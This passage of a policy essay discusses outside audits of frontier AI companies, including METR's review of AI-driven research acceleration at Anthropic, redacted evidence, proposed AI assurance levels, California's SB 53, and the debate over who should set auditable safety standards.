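METR's longest published investigation ran from August to October 2026 and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of their progress, and let METR interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The newspaper notes that this work is separate from METR's investigation of the recent hacking incidents.

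METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Even readers who had archived and timestamped the public report on the day it came out would have had no way of knowing this.

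METR may be wrong about the size of the effect. It warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that software can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. Its staff disagreed somewhat.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge for themselves whether the contents are true. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. He also wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

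METR described the terms in a statement that appears in German translation in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. It could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR provided a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

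McCandlish's reason for the redactions is plausible, but he could have made them easier to check later. Anthropic could publish a salted commitment to each redacted passage and open it in, say, two years, when the evidence would no longer be useful to competitors.

The investigation may also lead to a dispute over whether Anthropic complied with its own policy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had read her colleagues' report and the Responsible Scaling Policy. It appeared to her that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. Anyone comparing that analysis with Cotra's reading will need the policy's wording from the months in question.

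### Audits by invitation and by law

Each of these investigations depended on a company's consent and had its own terms. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants to make such work more regular. Its founder, Miles Brundage, was the lead author of the 2020 paper on verifiable claims. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he and his co-authors published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At level 4, auditors check continuously and use methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

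A scale like this is useful because "independently reviewed" can describe anything from an afternoon reading a PDF to months analyzing the company's internal data. The Hugging Face investigation would presumably rank near the bottom, because it was short and narrow and OpenAI assembled the data.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable choice. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Such an evaluator could see test results as they arrived instead of reconstructing events weeks later from whatever the company supplied. But someone who works alongside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to embarrass them.

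In early November, McCandlish still described the embedded evaluators as a commitment, separate from the work METR had just finished. As of December 2026, neither company seems to have published findings from an embedded evaluator.

Illinois has gone further than California's SB 53 by requiring independent audits of frontier developers, but only from 2028.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published on 10 November, deals with how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to verify their claims. Singer and colleagues consider the act a critical first step, and they want California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and to make sure the state gets enough information about serious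 incidents.

Independent auditors may be hard to find, because few people know the field well enough to audit a frontier developer, and many of them have worked for one or might want to. The report's list of contributors illustrates the problem. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, is now at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. They worked on the report before these moves, and nothing suggests that anyone behaved improperly.

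### The argument over audits

Supporters of audits think self-reporting fails without them. ARI warns that without a robust requirement for outside verification, SB 53 may be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. It cites the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gave the example of tobacco companies that distorted public understanding despite the evidence. METR's reviews support this view. The missing survey answer was a small error in a document from a company that had invited scrutiny, and METR found it only through private correspondence.

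Gallagher agrees that self-evaluation doesn't work but thinks audits alone would achieve little, because the companies also write the rules. Her main example is Anthropic's undemanding Compliance Framework.

There is some evidence that the rules are too vague to audit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard for an auditor to show that a company failed to follow its framework.

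The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, as it draws on practices that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had written down, and the companies' actual practice may be better or worse. But they found that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most of the companies could promise much more by copying one another.

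Ball objects to setting fixed standards while the technology is changing so fast. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical details, but doubts that the companies should write them either. She points to financial auditing, where an independent board sets the accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to work out how to achieve them, but no such institution exists yet.

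These objections are strong against an auditor who certifies that a company is safe, but much weaker against one who checks facts. METR did not need an agreed safety standard to discover that one employee out of 16 had not answered a question. An auditor would not need one to check whether a developer ran all the tests in its system card, or whether its internal logs contain incidents it failed to report. Such checks could start now, while people still disagree about standards. However, they would not have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex unless the auditor also had the authority to decide what OpenAI's framework meant.

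None of the twelve frameworks commits the developer to letting outside evaluators publish without interference. An auditor who discovers a false statement and can't publish the finding may still help the company improve, but readers will go on believing the statement.

Developers can have good reasons to redact an audit, and a regulator could see the full version. A general veto over publication is harder to defend. To reassure readers, a developer could give up that veto and sign and log the terms of each audit before it begins, including its scope, the auditor's access, what the developer may remove and when the findings are due. If no findings appeared by that date, anyone reading the log could ask why.
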